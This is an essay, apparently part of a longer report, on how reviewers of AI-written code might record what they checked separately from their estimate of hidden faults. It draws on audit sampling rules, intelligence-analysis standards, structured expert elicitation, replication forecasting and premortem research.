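of error. The auditor has found $400 of this, so the remaining $7,600 is an estimate of what is in the 1,900 invoices that nobody checked. In a two-part record, the $400 would go in the first field and the $7,600 in the second, with the sampling method as its grounds.

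Estimated errors can change what the auditor does. Suppose the auditor decides that errors totaling $10,000 would matter to people who rely on the accounts. The known $400 is far below that limit, but the projected $8,000 is close to it, and the projection may miss further errors. Under ISA 450, an auditor whose running total approaches the limit must consider whether to change the audit plan.

How much to trust the $8,000 depends on how the $400 arose. If every sampled invoice was $4 too high because the supplier added a fee the contract doesn't allow, the true total is probably near $8,000. If one invoice was $400 too high and the other 99 were right, the projection is the same but much less reliable. If 60 of the 2,000 invoices were $400 too high, the true total would be $24,000, but about one in five random samples of 100 would still include at most one of them.

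When auditors test a sample of individual items, the FRC's sampling standard, ISA (UK) 530, requires them to project the errors they find onto the full set. They can treat an error as a one-off anomaly only in "extremely rare" circumstances, after extra work has given them a high degree of certainty that it doesn't represent the rest of the set. A similar rule would be useful in AI review, where reviewers may be tempted to fix the one bug they found and assume that the unread files are fine.

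The projection fails if the sample isn't representative, and auditors often get this wrong. According to ICAS's *FRC's thematic review of audit sampling*, a summary by the Scottish accountants' institute, the regulator found that auditors frequently picked items haphazardly instead of randomly, which risked bias and inaccurate projections. Code reviewers probably have a bigger problem. If the reviewer of the checkout change finds one bug in three files, simple projection gives two more in the other six. But the reviewer may have started with the riskiest files, and nine files written for different purposes are much less alike than 2,000 invoices. (Software engineers have other methods for estimating missed defects, which a later section covers.)

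ISA 450 has no separate category for an auditor's hunch that doesn't come from a sample. Auditors must respond when the errors they have found suggest that others exist, for example because a control has broken down. But they must document only the errors they have accumulated, the size below which they ignored errors, and their conclusion about whether the uncorrected errors matter, not the probability that they missed something.

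### Likelihood and confidence in intelligence reports

US intelligence agencies ask for that kind of probability more directly. Their common rules are in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence usually known as ICD 203. Under it, analysts should clearly distinguish the information they use from their assumptions and judgments. An assumption is something the analyst supposes to frame or support an argument, and a judgment is a conclusion based on information, analysis and assumptions.

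In the checkout example, the information is that the reviewer ran the tests and they passed. An assumption might be that the tests cover refunds, and the judgment is that a serious fault is unlikely. Writing down the assumption lets someone else check it. When an argument depends on an assumption, analysts should state it and explain what would follow if it were wrong. Where appropriate, they should also name future signs that would change their judgment. A reviewer could do the same in the second field with a note such as "raise to 60% if the refund tests are empty."

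When analysts express a likelihood in words, they must use one of two fixed sets of terms. One set is:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Readers can check a judgment written in these terms against what happened, but the terms are coarse. Two reviewers who put the chance that a change is faulty at 22% and 44% would both write "unlikely". The percentages would be more useful to a manager choosing which changes to recheck.

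Analysts must also keep likelihood apart from confidence. Likelihood is how probable an event is, and confidence is how good the basis for that estimate is, including the amount and quality of the sources. An analyst could give a 50% chance both to a fair coin landing heads and to a foreign minister resigning, but be highly confident in the first estimate and have hardly any basis for the second. ICD 203 prohibits analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because a reader could easily take "high confidence" to mean "very likely".

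Confidence in this sense would add information to a two-part record, unlike the confidence in a verdict that METR's maintainers reported. A 25% estimate based on a fault rate measured over hundreds of similar changes should hardly move if the reviewer reads one more file. If the 25% came from a vague feeling, one more file might move it to 5% or 80%, so further checking is more useful.

Congress pushed the agencies towards these rules after two failures, the September 11 attacks and the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs. According to the National Intelligence University, the estimate, whose flawed analysis preceded the war, used confidence language without explaining it. In 2004, Congress passed a law requiring evaluations of whether intelligence reports properly expressed uncertainty or confidence, and the first version of ICD 203 followed in 2007. This history explains why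 the agencies wanted the distinction, but it isn't evidence that analysts' judgments became more accurate once they had to make it.

### Does the form of the record change the judgment?

Auditing has better evidence on this. Agoglia, Kida and Hanno (2003), in *The Effects of Alternative Justification Memos on the Judgments of Audit Reviewees and Reviewers*, gave auditors a detailed case based on a real company where fraud had occurred. The auditors judged how well the company's control environment (its management culture and basic safeguards) would prevent fraud, and justified their answers in one of three kinds of memo. A supporting memo gave evidence for the auditor's conclusion, a balanced memo gave important evidence on both sides, and a component memo gave evidence on both sides for each part of the control environment.

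Auditors who wrote a component memo, which looks like the most thorough format, were more inclined than the others to believe that the controls would prevent fraud. Agoglia, Kida and Hanno suggest that the format drew attention to the company's strengths. Most of the evidence about a company can be favorable even when someone there is committing fraud, so an auditor who has to fill in every part of the memo will list many strengths.

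In a follow-up study, *The Effect of Fraud Assessment Documentation Structure on Auditors' Ability to Identify Control Weaknesses*, Agoglia, Beaudoin and Tsakumis updated the case, which contained 126 pieces of evidence, and recruited 108 auditors from large international firms. Half, who averaged four years' experience, each wrote one of the three memos and then rated ten risk factors from 1 (highly likely to be a problem) to 10 (highly unlikely). Four of the ten were real weaknesses, according to three outside experts and people who had worked on the actual audit. The other half, who were more senior, each read one memo and its author's ratings, then rated the same factors.

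| | Supporting memo | Balanced memo | Component memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces of evidence written down | 21.0 | 27.9 | 51.9 |
| Share that was favorable | 43.5% | 49.6% | 62.8% |
| Writers' average rating of the four weaknesses | 3.89 | 3.94 | 5.61 |
| Writers' average distance from the experts' ratings | 1.69 | 1.64 | 2.89 |
| Second readers' average rating of the four weaknesses | 4.04 | 3.92 | 4.60 |

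Auditors who wrote component memos recorded about twice as much evidence as the others but were worse at recognizing the weaknesses. The three groups didn't differ significantly in their ratings of the six strengths, so the memo writers weren't simply more generous about everything. The likely explanation is dilution, meaning that four serious problems each get less weight in a memo with 50 observations than in one with 20.

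A two-part record could have the same problem. A form with a box for each file, test and requirement would produce a long list of things that work, and the reviewer might then estimate a lower chance of a hidden fault than the evidence justifies. The experiment does not show that separating observation from judgment is harmful, because all three groups combined the two in a memo, and the component and balanced formats differed in how much information they required.

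There was almost no difference between the supporting and balanced memos, so asking for evidence on both sides doesn't seem to have helped in that case. It did help in an experiment reported in *Improving Auditors' Consideration of Evidence Contradicting Management's Estimate Assumptions* (Austin, Hammersley and Ricci, 2019). Auditors evaluated a biased estimate made by a company's management. Some focused on documenting evidence that supported their preliminary conclusion, and others on documenting evidence for and against it. The second group were less dismissive of evidence that contradicted management, evaluated the estimate better and took better action afterwards. Austin and colleagues conclude that the balanced focus changed how auditors interpreted the evidence, not just how much of it they wrote down.

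The results may differ because the auditors started with different leanings. Austin and colleagues say auditors initially prefer to support management's accounting, and a request for contrary evidence works against that preference. In the fraud case, auditors writing supporting memos were free to conclude that the controls were weak and collect evidence for that, and on average less than half of what they wrote down was favorable. If initial leanings do explain the difference, a second field would help most where reviewers are inclined to approve, as they may well be when an AI-written change arrives with a polished description and passing tests.

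### Does the record help the next person?

The rules on working papers mainly benefit a second reader, such as a supervisor, an inspector or next year's auditor. A reader who knows which 100 invoices an auditor checked, and not only that the auditor was satisfied, can repeat the work or check different ones. The FRC also considers that auditors reinforce the quality of their own significant judgments by documenting them. The experiments by Austin and colleagues and on the three memos suggest that this effect depends on what the auditor has to write.

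The follow-up study by Agoglia and colleagues offers mixed evidence about the second reader. The senior auditors corrected much of the error caused by component memos, and their average ratings no longer differed significantly between the formats, but the correction depended on experience. Among those who read component memos, auditors with more experience of this kind of review rated the weaknesses 3.79 on average. Those with less experience rated them 5.03, not far below the memo writers' 5.61, so a record can pass on the first person's mistake along with their evidence.

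The study can't show whether the memos helped, because every senior auditor received one. They also had the full case file, so they could correct a poor memo from the original evidence. A person reviewing someone else's assessment of a long coding session may not have time to do that. And since the senior auditors saw the memo and the ratings together, it is unclear which influenced the less experienced group. An organization using two-part records could show the second reviewer the observation record first, and the latent judgment only after they have made their own estimate. The second reviewer would then still know what the first had checked, but would be less influenced by the first reviewer's estimate.

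### When a recorded doubt can be used against its author

The main objection to recording doubts is that people will write defensively. Suppose the reviewer enters a 25% chance of a fault, the shop releases the change anyway, and thousands of customers pay twice. A lawyer who obtains the form can argue that the company knew about the risk. Agoglia and colleagues point out that audit working papers can already become evidence in litigation.

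To protect themselves or their employer, reviewers could write 1% every time, so that no form contains an embarrassing warning, or 40% every time, so that nobody can accuse them of missing a fault. Either way, the estimates would have no discrimination, like Ana's. Belief-aware training would also be less effective, because it depends on the belief that actually produced the rating.

*Justification of Decisions in Auditing* (Koonce, Anderson and Marchant, 1995) reports an experiment on audit planning in which auditors who had received inconsistent evidence, or none, wrote more justifications in their memos than those who had received corroborating evidence. They may have been protecting themselves, or the decision may just have needed more explanation, so the result doesn't settle whether auditors write defensively. The experiments on memo formats don't settle it either, because they varied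 the format and not the consequences for the writer.

A recent case shows that the fear can be reasonable. Just Security reports that the US Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, fired the acting chair of the National Intelligence Council and his deputy within days of the release of a council assessment. Gabbard's deputy chief of staff said they were removed for "politicizing intelligence". The case doesn't show how other analysts changed their writing afterwards, but some might understandably have become more cautious.

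One reply is that leaving information out of the file is risky too. An auditor who omits contradictory information on a significant issue breaks the PCAOB's rules. If the file later seems incomplete, the auditor has to show that the work was sufficient, and an oral explanation alone isn't enough. A junior auditor who recorded a disagreement is also in a better position than one who only remembers it. These protections work well for information that an inspector can find independently but poorly for a private suspicion, because nobody can prove that a reviewer who wrote 1% believed 25%.

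Another response is to protect the writer. ODNI instructs analysts not to avoid difficult judgments to reduce the risk of being wrong, and it has an ombuds with whom they can raise concerns confidentially. But they normally have to use their own agency's procedures first, and the confidentiality doesn't cover significant misconduct or violations of law. An AI company could go further by hiding reviewers' names from their managers, or by using the estimates only for training and rechecking, not for appraising staff. It would then lose some of the benefit of learning which reviewers to trust. Hiding names also wouldn't protect the company from a court order. The company could also pay reviewers for accurate estimates, an option covered in a later section.

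Defensive writing can also be rote without being dishonest. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, warns that the intelligence agencies' standards could become a performative bureaucratic exercise. The equivalent in AI review would be a reviewer who types "possible edge cases, 10%" on every form. This problem seems at least as likely as fear of lawsuits, and legal protection would not prevent it.

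### What the EU AI Act requires

Under the FRC's *AI in audit* (2025), auditors who use AI tools must document them in the audit file in line with ISA 230. The EU AI Act also has rules on records and human oversight, mainly for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. An assistant that writes code for an online shop would not usually count as high-risk.

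Article 12 of the Act requires providers to build high-risk systems that automatically record events while operating, to help people identify risks and monitor the system after its release. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, the Act generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The logs must identify the people who verified the match, but they don't have to record how sure those people were.

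Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. An overseer who suspects a hidden error can therefore act on the suspicion, but the article doesn't require them to write it down.

Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties start on August 2, 2026 for most high-risk systems and on August 2, 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 at the latest, respectively. The current consolidated text shows whether a duty already applies.

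Article 26 applies to deployers, the organizations that use these systems. They must assign oversight to competent people and keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, they must also notify the provider and the authorities and suspend use. This is the closest the three articles come to a latent judgment, because a deployer can have such a reason before any harm has occurred. Article 26 does not require deployers to collect reviewers' estimates for individual outputs. If a deployer collected them anyway, a run of high estimates could help establish that it had reason to act. That is useful for safety, but it may also make some companies reluctant to ask for estimates.

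## How should a reviewer be asked for an estimate of what they did not see?

"Could this cause problems?" is a poor question for filling the second field, because almost any change to a program could. The truthful answer is nearly always yes, and no later event can show that it was wrong. Disciplines that often lack data, such as ecology and health economics, use a more careful approach called structured expert elicitation. Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, describe it as using a procedure fixed in advance to turn what experts know about an uncertain quantity into probabilities.

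One such procedure is the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Hemming, Burgman and colleagues (2017) wrote *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol* for conservation scientists but consider the protocol suitable for many other fields. Several people study a question, and each privately gives a lowest plausible, a highest plausible and a best estimate. They then see everyone's estimates and reasons without names, discuss them, and privately estimate again. The organizers combine the final estimates with a formula, so the group doesn't have to agree.

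### A question with a checkable answer

For the checkout change, the reviewer could answer this question instead:

> If the shop releases this change as it stands, what is the chance that an engineer will confirm within 90 days that it introduced a fault that affected a customer at checkout?

The words "as it stands" matter because a high estimate may lead the shop to fix the change first, and the absence of complaints would then prove nothing about the estimate. Without a deadline, a pessimist could always reply that the fault hasn't appeared yet. The engineer's confirmation settles who decides, and the mention of a customer excludes untidy code. A reviewer with a different worry needs a different question:

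| Concern | Checkable question |
|---|---|
| Hidden error | Would a second engineer who spent a day on all nine files find a fault that must be fixed before release? |
| Unseen action | Does the agent's command log show that it opened the file with the payment passwords? |
| Downstream harm | If the shop adds a second currency within a year, will this change cause any customer to pay the wrong amount? |

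A checkable question can miss what people care about. Researchers at the University of Melbourne encountered this problem in repliCATS, a project in which groups estimated whether published findings would replicate, meaning that a new study would get a statistically significant result in the same direction. Fraser, Bush and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation*, point out that a badly designed study can replicate very well. If its outcome measure overlaps with the supposed cause, the two will be correlated every time someone repeats the study. The checkout change could likewise get through its 90 days only because hardly anyone asked for a refund. The form should therefore include space for concerns the question doesn't cover.

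People also interpret the same question differently. Fraser and colleagues found these differences hard to eliminate even with written definitions, so they encouraged participants to explain how they interpreted the terms. Asking reviewers to restate the event in their own words would be an easy way to find such differences, for example if one reviewer counts a slow page as a fault.

### Five engineers and one change

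Suppose five engineers at the shop answer the 90-day question:

| Engineer | Lowest to highest | Best estimate before discussion | Best estimate after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 10–40% | 25% | 45% |
| Emil | 5–20% | 10% | 30% |
| Farah | 20–70% | 40% | 45% |
| Goran | 5–30% | 15% | 35% |
| Hana | 2–15% | 5% | 20% |
| Average | | 19% | 35% |

Farah had noticed that the refund tests run without checking anything, and the others raised their estimates when they heard this. Her finding belongs in the observation record because anyone can check it in the test file. Hana still thinks a fault is much less likely than Farah does, and she can say so under the protocol.

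The engineers estimate privately at first so that nobody starts from a colleague's number. They give the lowest and highest values before the best one because this is supposed to make them think of arguments on both sides, though Fraser and colleagues acknowledge some evidence against that sequence. (A premortem, in which people imagine that the change has already failed, is another way to prompt such arguments.)

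A range means something different for a quantity than for the chance of a one-off event. If the question were how many customers will pay twice, the true number would eventually fall inside or outside each engineer's range, and ranges given with 80% confidence should contain it about eight times in ten. But a bug report can't show whether the chance of a fault was between 10% and 40%, because the fault either appears or doesn't. The width of the range can still indicate how unsure Dina is about her 25%, much like the confidence levels intelligence analysts attach to a likelihood.

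### Delphi and Cooke's method

In the Delphi method, the engineers would answer separately without talking to each other, receive a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. Organizers expect the answers to converge, but Soares and colleagues found no settled definition of consensus; studies used anything from 51% to 80% agreement. The European Food Safety Authority's version avoids this problem by fixing the number of rounds and then averaging the answers. Delphi keeps loud people from overriding quiet ones, but if the engineers had seen only a summary of numbers, they might not have learned about Farah's empty tests.

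Cooke's classical method gives more weight to experts who estimate well on seed questions, which TU Delft's *2.2.1 Questions of interest and calibration questions* describes as questions whose answers the organizers already know. Experts earn a high weight by giving narrow ranges that still contain the truth about as often as they should. In one study that Soares and colleagues describe, experts forecast antibiotic resistance, and the ten seed questions were about resistance rates in earlier years.

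Suppose three engineers estimate 10%, 20% and 60%. A plain average gives 30%. If the third engineer's record earned a weight of 0.6 and the others got 0.2 each, the result would be

0.2 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% + 0.6 × 60% = 42%

The shop could use old changes as seed questions and hide the later bug reports from the reviewer. This would work only while the old changes resembled the new ones, and a new version of the coding agent might make different mistakes.

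In IDEA, people give estimates privately in two rounds, as in Delphi, but with open discussion in between. Their estimates can be combined using Cooke's weights. The discussion seems particularly useful for code review, where each engineer may have read different files. The evidence for using several people is stronger than the evidence for any particular weighting. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, had 76 people in eight groups estimate 14 future measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and turtle strandings. The groups' combined estimates almost always outperformed those of individuals, and the second round improved both.

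### How well people predicted replications

The repliCATS project closely parallels the second field. Its participants estimated the chance that a paper's claim would replicate. They could read the paper's methods and statistics but couldn't see what another team would find by repeating the study, just as a code reviewer can't see what is in the unread files. For some claims, other researchers ran the new study.

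*Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (Wintle, Smith and colleagues, 2023) reports the project's first test, held at a two-day workshop in 2019. Twenty-five people, mostly graduate students and early-career psychologists, formed five groups, and every group assessed the same 25 claims. Participants worked alone on each claim for about 15 minutes and discussed it for another 15. Researchers had already tried to replicate all 25 claims, but the facilitators didn't know the results.

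The average estimate was on the correct side of 50% for 21 of the 25 claims (84%). Discrimination was 0.94, where 1 is a perfect score. Discussion helped a little. Of the 625 best estimates, 254 moved closer to the truth, 121 moved away and 250 stayed the same. One participant had missed a mismatch between the sample size and the reported statistics, and lowered an estimate from 70% to 50% after someone explained it.

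These numbers probably overstate how well the method works. Most of the papers were in the participants' own field, and the replication results were already public. The organizers excluded claims that had received media attention and told anyone who was sure of an outcome to stay out of the discussion, but Fraser and colleagues expected participants to know some of the answers anyway.

Two later tests gave weaker results. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) compared repliCATS estimates with 37 new, independent replications. Median accuracy was 68% (range 59% to 78%), and median discrimination was 0.76. Prediction markets, where people trade bets on the outcomes, reached 73% accuracy and the same discrimination. The Center for Open Science's press release, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New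 Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), gives 76% for repliCATS, a figure from its best-performing metric. In the wider research program, 49% of 164 papers replicated. If the 37 were typical, giving the same answer every time would have been right about half the time, so the groups did have real information.

The other test is more discouraging. Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, used papers that had not yet been peer reviewed. Of 29 claims with an adequate replication, 19 held up. After discussion, people with research experience classified 61% of claims correctly and beginners 69%. Marcoci and colleagues describe this as better than chance, which is true if chance means 50%, but predicting success every time would have been right about 66% of the claims.

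Experienced participants expected 65% of the claims to replicate on average, almost exactly the true rate, but their estimates correlated only weakly with which ones did (0.25, not statistically significant). They resembled Ana, the reviewer who gave every change the same well-calibrated 25%. After discussion, group-level accuracy fell from 69% to 64% for experienced participants and rose from 59% to 66% for beginners, although with 29 claims, a change of a few points may reflect only one or two claims.

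The team running the prediction market used a simple calculation to set its starting prices from each original study's p-value, a standard measure of how surprising the data would be if there were no effect. Those prices alone were on the correct side for 76% of claims, which was better than the groups did. An AI company should make a similar comparison before relying on reviewers' estimates. If the agent's past fault rate and the number of changed files predict faults as well as the reviewers' estimates do, the estimates add little to a decision about what to recheck.

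It is also hard to know in advance whose estimates to trust. Wintle and colleagues found that people who knew more statistics were somewhat more accurate after discussion, but Marcoci and colleagues found no trait that reliably predicted accuracy. The width of a person's range was more useful, since for each extra 10 points between their lowest and highest values on a claim, their initial best estimate was about 2.4 points further from the correct answer. This held only for individual judgments, and reviewers who usually gave wide ranges were no less accurate overall.

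Half an hour from each of five people is two and a half hours per claim, which no company could spend on every AI-written change. The full protocol might suit a major release, while a single reviewer could still use the question and the three estimates. Checking directly is sometimes better than estimating. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, conclude that forecasts have some value but that running a replication is much more informative. The shop would probably also learn more from reading the other six files than from five opinions about them.

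### Numbers or words

A form could ask for a word such as "unlikely" instead of a percentage. Reviewers may find words more comfortable, and a number can suggest precision they don't have. But people disagree about what the words mean. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) found that readers often took the panel's probability terms to mean values closer to 50% than the official definitions specified.

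Fixed definitions reduce this problem but still lose information. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, rounded a very large set of numerical forecasts of world events to the categories that intelligence analysts use, and the forecasts became less accurate. So the extra digits carried some information, at least for people who forecast regularly and learned how their questions turned out. But a code reviewer who rarely hears what happened after release may not be able to distinguish 22% from 28%.

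Numbers can also be averaged, unlike phrases such as "unlikely" and "quite possible", and the calculation that recovers a reviewer's values from ratings and beliefs needs a probability. Hemming and colleagues report that the usual assessments of the Great Barrier Reef use categories from "very good" to "very poor", and that many of the experts involved would prefer something more detailed. For AI review, it is probably best to ask for the estimate as a percentage and the reasons in words. In the study by Wintle and colleagues, people who gave a wider variety of reasons were slightly more accurate.

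### Do the two fields stay separate?

A reviewer who fills in two fields on a form may still be making only one judgment. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike noticed that army officers' ratings of their subordinates' intelligence, physique, leadership and character were more closely correlated than seemed plausible. He called this the halo effect, in which a general impression of a person influences the ratings of particular qualities.

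Something similar seems to happen when experts rate AI. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI replies to invented mental health messages on eight scales, including the severity of potential harm and its likelihood. The ratings on those two scales correlated at 0.914, even though a reply could carry a tiny risk of a death or a high risk of mild upset. The psychiatrists had a detailed description of every point on each scale and had practiced together for 90 minutes.

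Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists relied on an overall sense of risk, but a correlation can't rule out that the most dangerous replies really were the most likely to do harm. The ratings for empathy and for being clear about the AI's limits correlated at 0.90 for one psychiatrist and 0.05 for another, so the tendency to rely on an overall sense may depend a lot on the person.

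The two parts of the record should show some correlation even without a halo effect, because a reviewer who finds a bug in one file has good reason to suspect the others. A fairer test would give reviewers two versions of a change with the same visible faults but different amounts hidden, for example one with no unread files and one with six. If the estimates for the two versions are the same, the reviewers are probably repeating their general impression.

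The impression can come from the tone of the output. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo prompted language models to write more or less assertively and compared the factual errors that crowdworkers marked with those that experts found. The crowdworkers missed more errors when the writing was assertive. Those models are now several generations old, and the raters weren't specialists. But Jafari and colleagues used much newer models and certified psychiatrists, and their results give no reason to think that expertise keeps judgments separate. A coding agent's claim that it has handled every edge case might well have the same effect, so it would be sensible for reviewers to read the code and enter their first estimate before they see the agent's summary.

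### Which field should come first?

People may answer a question differently because of the one before it. Schwarz, Strack and Mai (1991), in *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Part-Whole Question Sequences*, asked people how satisfied they were with their relationship and with life as a whole. The answers correlated at 0.32 when the life question came first and 0.67 when the relationship question did. When the researchers introduced the two questions together, so that people knew both were coming, the correlation fell to 0.18. A later meta-analysis by Schimmack and Oishi (2005) found that order effects of this kind are usually much weaker. Still, showing reviewers both fields at the start and explaining what belongs in each takes little effort.

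On the repliCATS form, participants could comment on a claim's clarity and plausibility before they estimated its chance of replicating, and on its importance afterwards. Fraser and colleagues hoped that people who could say separately that a paper was badly written would be less likely to let that opinion affect their estimate. The idea is reasonable, but they don't report an experiment comparing the form with one that lacked those questions.

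Machine translation evaluation provides an example of recording observations first. Under an older system called MQM, trained annotators mark every error in a translation and classify it by type and severity, and a formula turns the marks into a score. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) proposes a simpler version. Raters highlight each stretch of text that contains an error, label it minor or major, and then choose an overall score from 0 to 100 themselves. In the paper's comparison on English-to-German translations, this method was faster and cheaper than MQM, gave results of similar quality, and did not require specialist annotators.

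The highlighted errors show what the score is based on, and the rater can still give a low score to a translation with no single glaring mistake. But the score covers only errors the rater saw, so the comparison doesn't show whether marking errors first would improve an estimate of those the rater missed.

Long lists of observations can backfire, as they did for the auditors whose component memos filled with a company's strengths. Translation raters list only faults. This suggests the observation record should ask for faults found and things left unchecked, but not every test that passed. The estimate of hidden faults would come next and the overall score last, since the score has to take both into account. A company could reverse the first two fields for a random sample of reviews to test whether the order matters.

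### When the question creates the answer

Reviewers who make up a number because the form demands one are a harder problem. Ghafouri and colleagues base their warning about such answers partly on opinion surveys from the 1960s, in which people asked the same political question months apart gave nearly unrelated answers. They also found that, in one set of AI ratings, one person scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another person scored two requests for instructions to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and 0 for harmfulness, even though the requests meant the same thing.

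Those are extreme cases. Across all the ratings of equivalent prompts in that second dataset, 71% of pairs were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. The ratings also concerned quality and harmfulness, for which there may be no correct answer. The checkout change either contains a fault or doesn't, but a reviewer can still make up a number when asked for an estimate.

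An estimate formed on the spot can still be informative. The repliCATS participants had probably never thought about most of the claims before they were asked, but in two of the three tests their estimates distinguished fairly well between claims that replicated and claims that didn't. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that answers people construct when asked a question can carry a partial signal. The problem for the second field is a number that doesn't depend on anything in the output.

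Several checks could reveal such numbers:

| Check | Example | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question | Show the same change again a month later | 25% the first time, 60% the second |
| Reverse the wording | Ask for the chance of a fault, and elsewhere for the chance of no fault | 25% and 60%, which should add up to 100% |
| Change what matters | Let the reviewer read five more files and find nothing | The estimate stays at 25% |
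| Offer "cannot tell" | Give the option to a random half of reviewers | Many of the 50% answers disappear |

Repeating questions is difficult with code, because a reviewer may remember the change and copy the earlier answer. A few repeats hidden among many reviews would be enough to estimate roughly how inconsistent reviewers are, and Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating only small subsets to keep the cost down. They also found that demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so the company can't avoid it just by hiring different people.

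Surveys that add an "I don't know" option get noticeably different distributions of answers, which suggests that some of the original answers had little basis. But busy reviewers could also choose "cannot tell" to save time. The repliCATS participants could leave their reasons blank, and the share who explained their replication estimate fell from 84% in the first round to 60% in the second. A reviewer who selects "cannot tell" should therefore give a short reason, such as "refund files unread, no record for this agent". The company should treat the answer as a reason to look further and never convert it to 0% or 50%.

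Consistent estimates aren't necessarily good ones. A reviewer who writes 10% on every form passes the repeat test. A reviewer who always counts slow pages as faults is also consistent, but is estimating something different from everyone else. The check with extra files would catch the first reviewer, and asking reviewers to describe the event in their own words would catch the second. Neither check can show that a 25% estimate should have been 5%, because that requires finding out which changes were faulty.

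## Does imagining a failure help reviewers notice hidden problems?

A well-worded question can draw out a suspicion the reviewer already has, but it doesn't help them think of faults they haven't considered. The premortem is meant to do that. People assume a plan has already failed, write down why, and then revise the plan.

*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes the usual procedure. The leader briefs a team on a project and then announces that it has failed spectacularly. For a few minutes, everyone privately writes down reasons for the failure, including those they would normally keep to themselves. They take turns reading out one reason at a time until the list is complete, and the project manager uses it to strengthen the plan. In one session, a man who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out that military planning software would take hours to run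 on some laptops in the field. Its developers had a faster method but had been reluctant to mention it.

In a premortem, people imagine that their plan has already failed and explain why, instead of discussing what might go wrong as they would in an ordinary critique. According to *pre mortem*, a training sheet based on Klein's ideas, people who look for weaknesses usually still assume that their plan will work, which limits what they think of.

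For the checkout change, the ordinary question would be "What might go wrong with this change?" A premortem version could read:

> The shop released this change as it stands. Within 90 days, an engineer confirmed that it had introduced a fault that affected customers at checkout. The fault was already in the code when you reviewed it. Write down the three most likely causes.

A reviewer could answer the ordinary question with "edge cases", but the premortem wording calls for something more specific, such as "a customer who clicked twice paid twice, because nothing in the unread payment file blocks a second request." The reviewer can then open that file. Until they do, the reason is a guess and belongs in the second field. They should enter the estimate last, in answer to the original 90-day question, which doesn't assume that anything failed.

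A premortem could help by leading the reviewer to list more reasons for a failure, become less confident that the output is sound, give better calibrated estimates, or find more real faults. People often treat evidence for one of these effects as evidence for another, as they do with the best-known statistic about premortems.

### The 30% claim

Klein's article cites a single study, by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989). He writes that imagining an event has already occurred (prospective hindsight) "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%." But Collins points out in *The premortem*, a short review of the evidence, that the study didn't assess the quality of the reasons. People who imagined that an event had certainly happened produced about 30% more reasons than people who considered that it might happen. A reviewer who lists thirteen possible causes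 of a checkout fault instead of ten may still not have identified the real one.

The health-services paper *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow* also misreports the 30%, presenting it as a gain in the accuracy of identifying future outcomes. This is even further from what Mitchell and colleagues measured.

They also found that certainty mattered more than whether the event was set in the past or the future. People gave longer explanations for events described as certain and drew more on specific episodes. If that carries over to reviewing, the prompt mainly needs to state as certain that a fault occurred, without an elaborate story about looking back from a future date.

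Whether a premortem produces more reasons may also depend on what it is compared with. In one comparison from later laboratory experiments, people who did a premortem listed more reasons than people who imagined a worst-case scenario, but in another they did not.

### Lower confidence

The evidence that premortems reduce confidence is better. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) divided 178 university students among five conditions and had them assess a plan for locking down during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Besides the premortem, the methods included a general critique, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons only. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as either list. Klein helped test his own technique, but other researchers have since found a similar effect.

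When the students then thought of solutions, their confidence rose again, most of all in the premortem group. A reviewer who imagines a double payment and then thinks of an easy fix might likewise feel reassured, even though nobody has made it. It would therefore be sensible to record the estimate before the reviewer starts thinking about repairs.

Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, in *Premortem*, gave 53 students a plan for having everyone at a university change their email password within five days of a possible security breach. Some imagined that the plan had failed completely, some that it had succeeded completely, and a control group did an unrelated task. Confidence fell more in the premortem group than in the others (p = 0.024). In a second experiment, with 43 students, confidence did not differ significantly between those who did a premortem alone and those who did one in a group. This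 is mildly encouraging for AI review, where most reviewers work alone, but a study of 43 people could easily miss a moderate difference.

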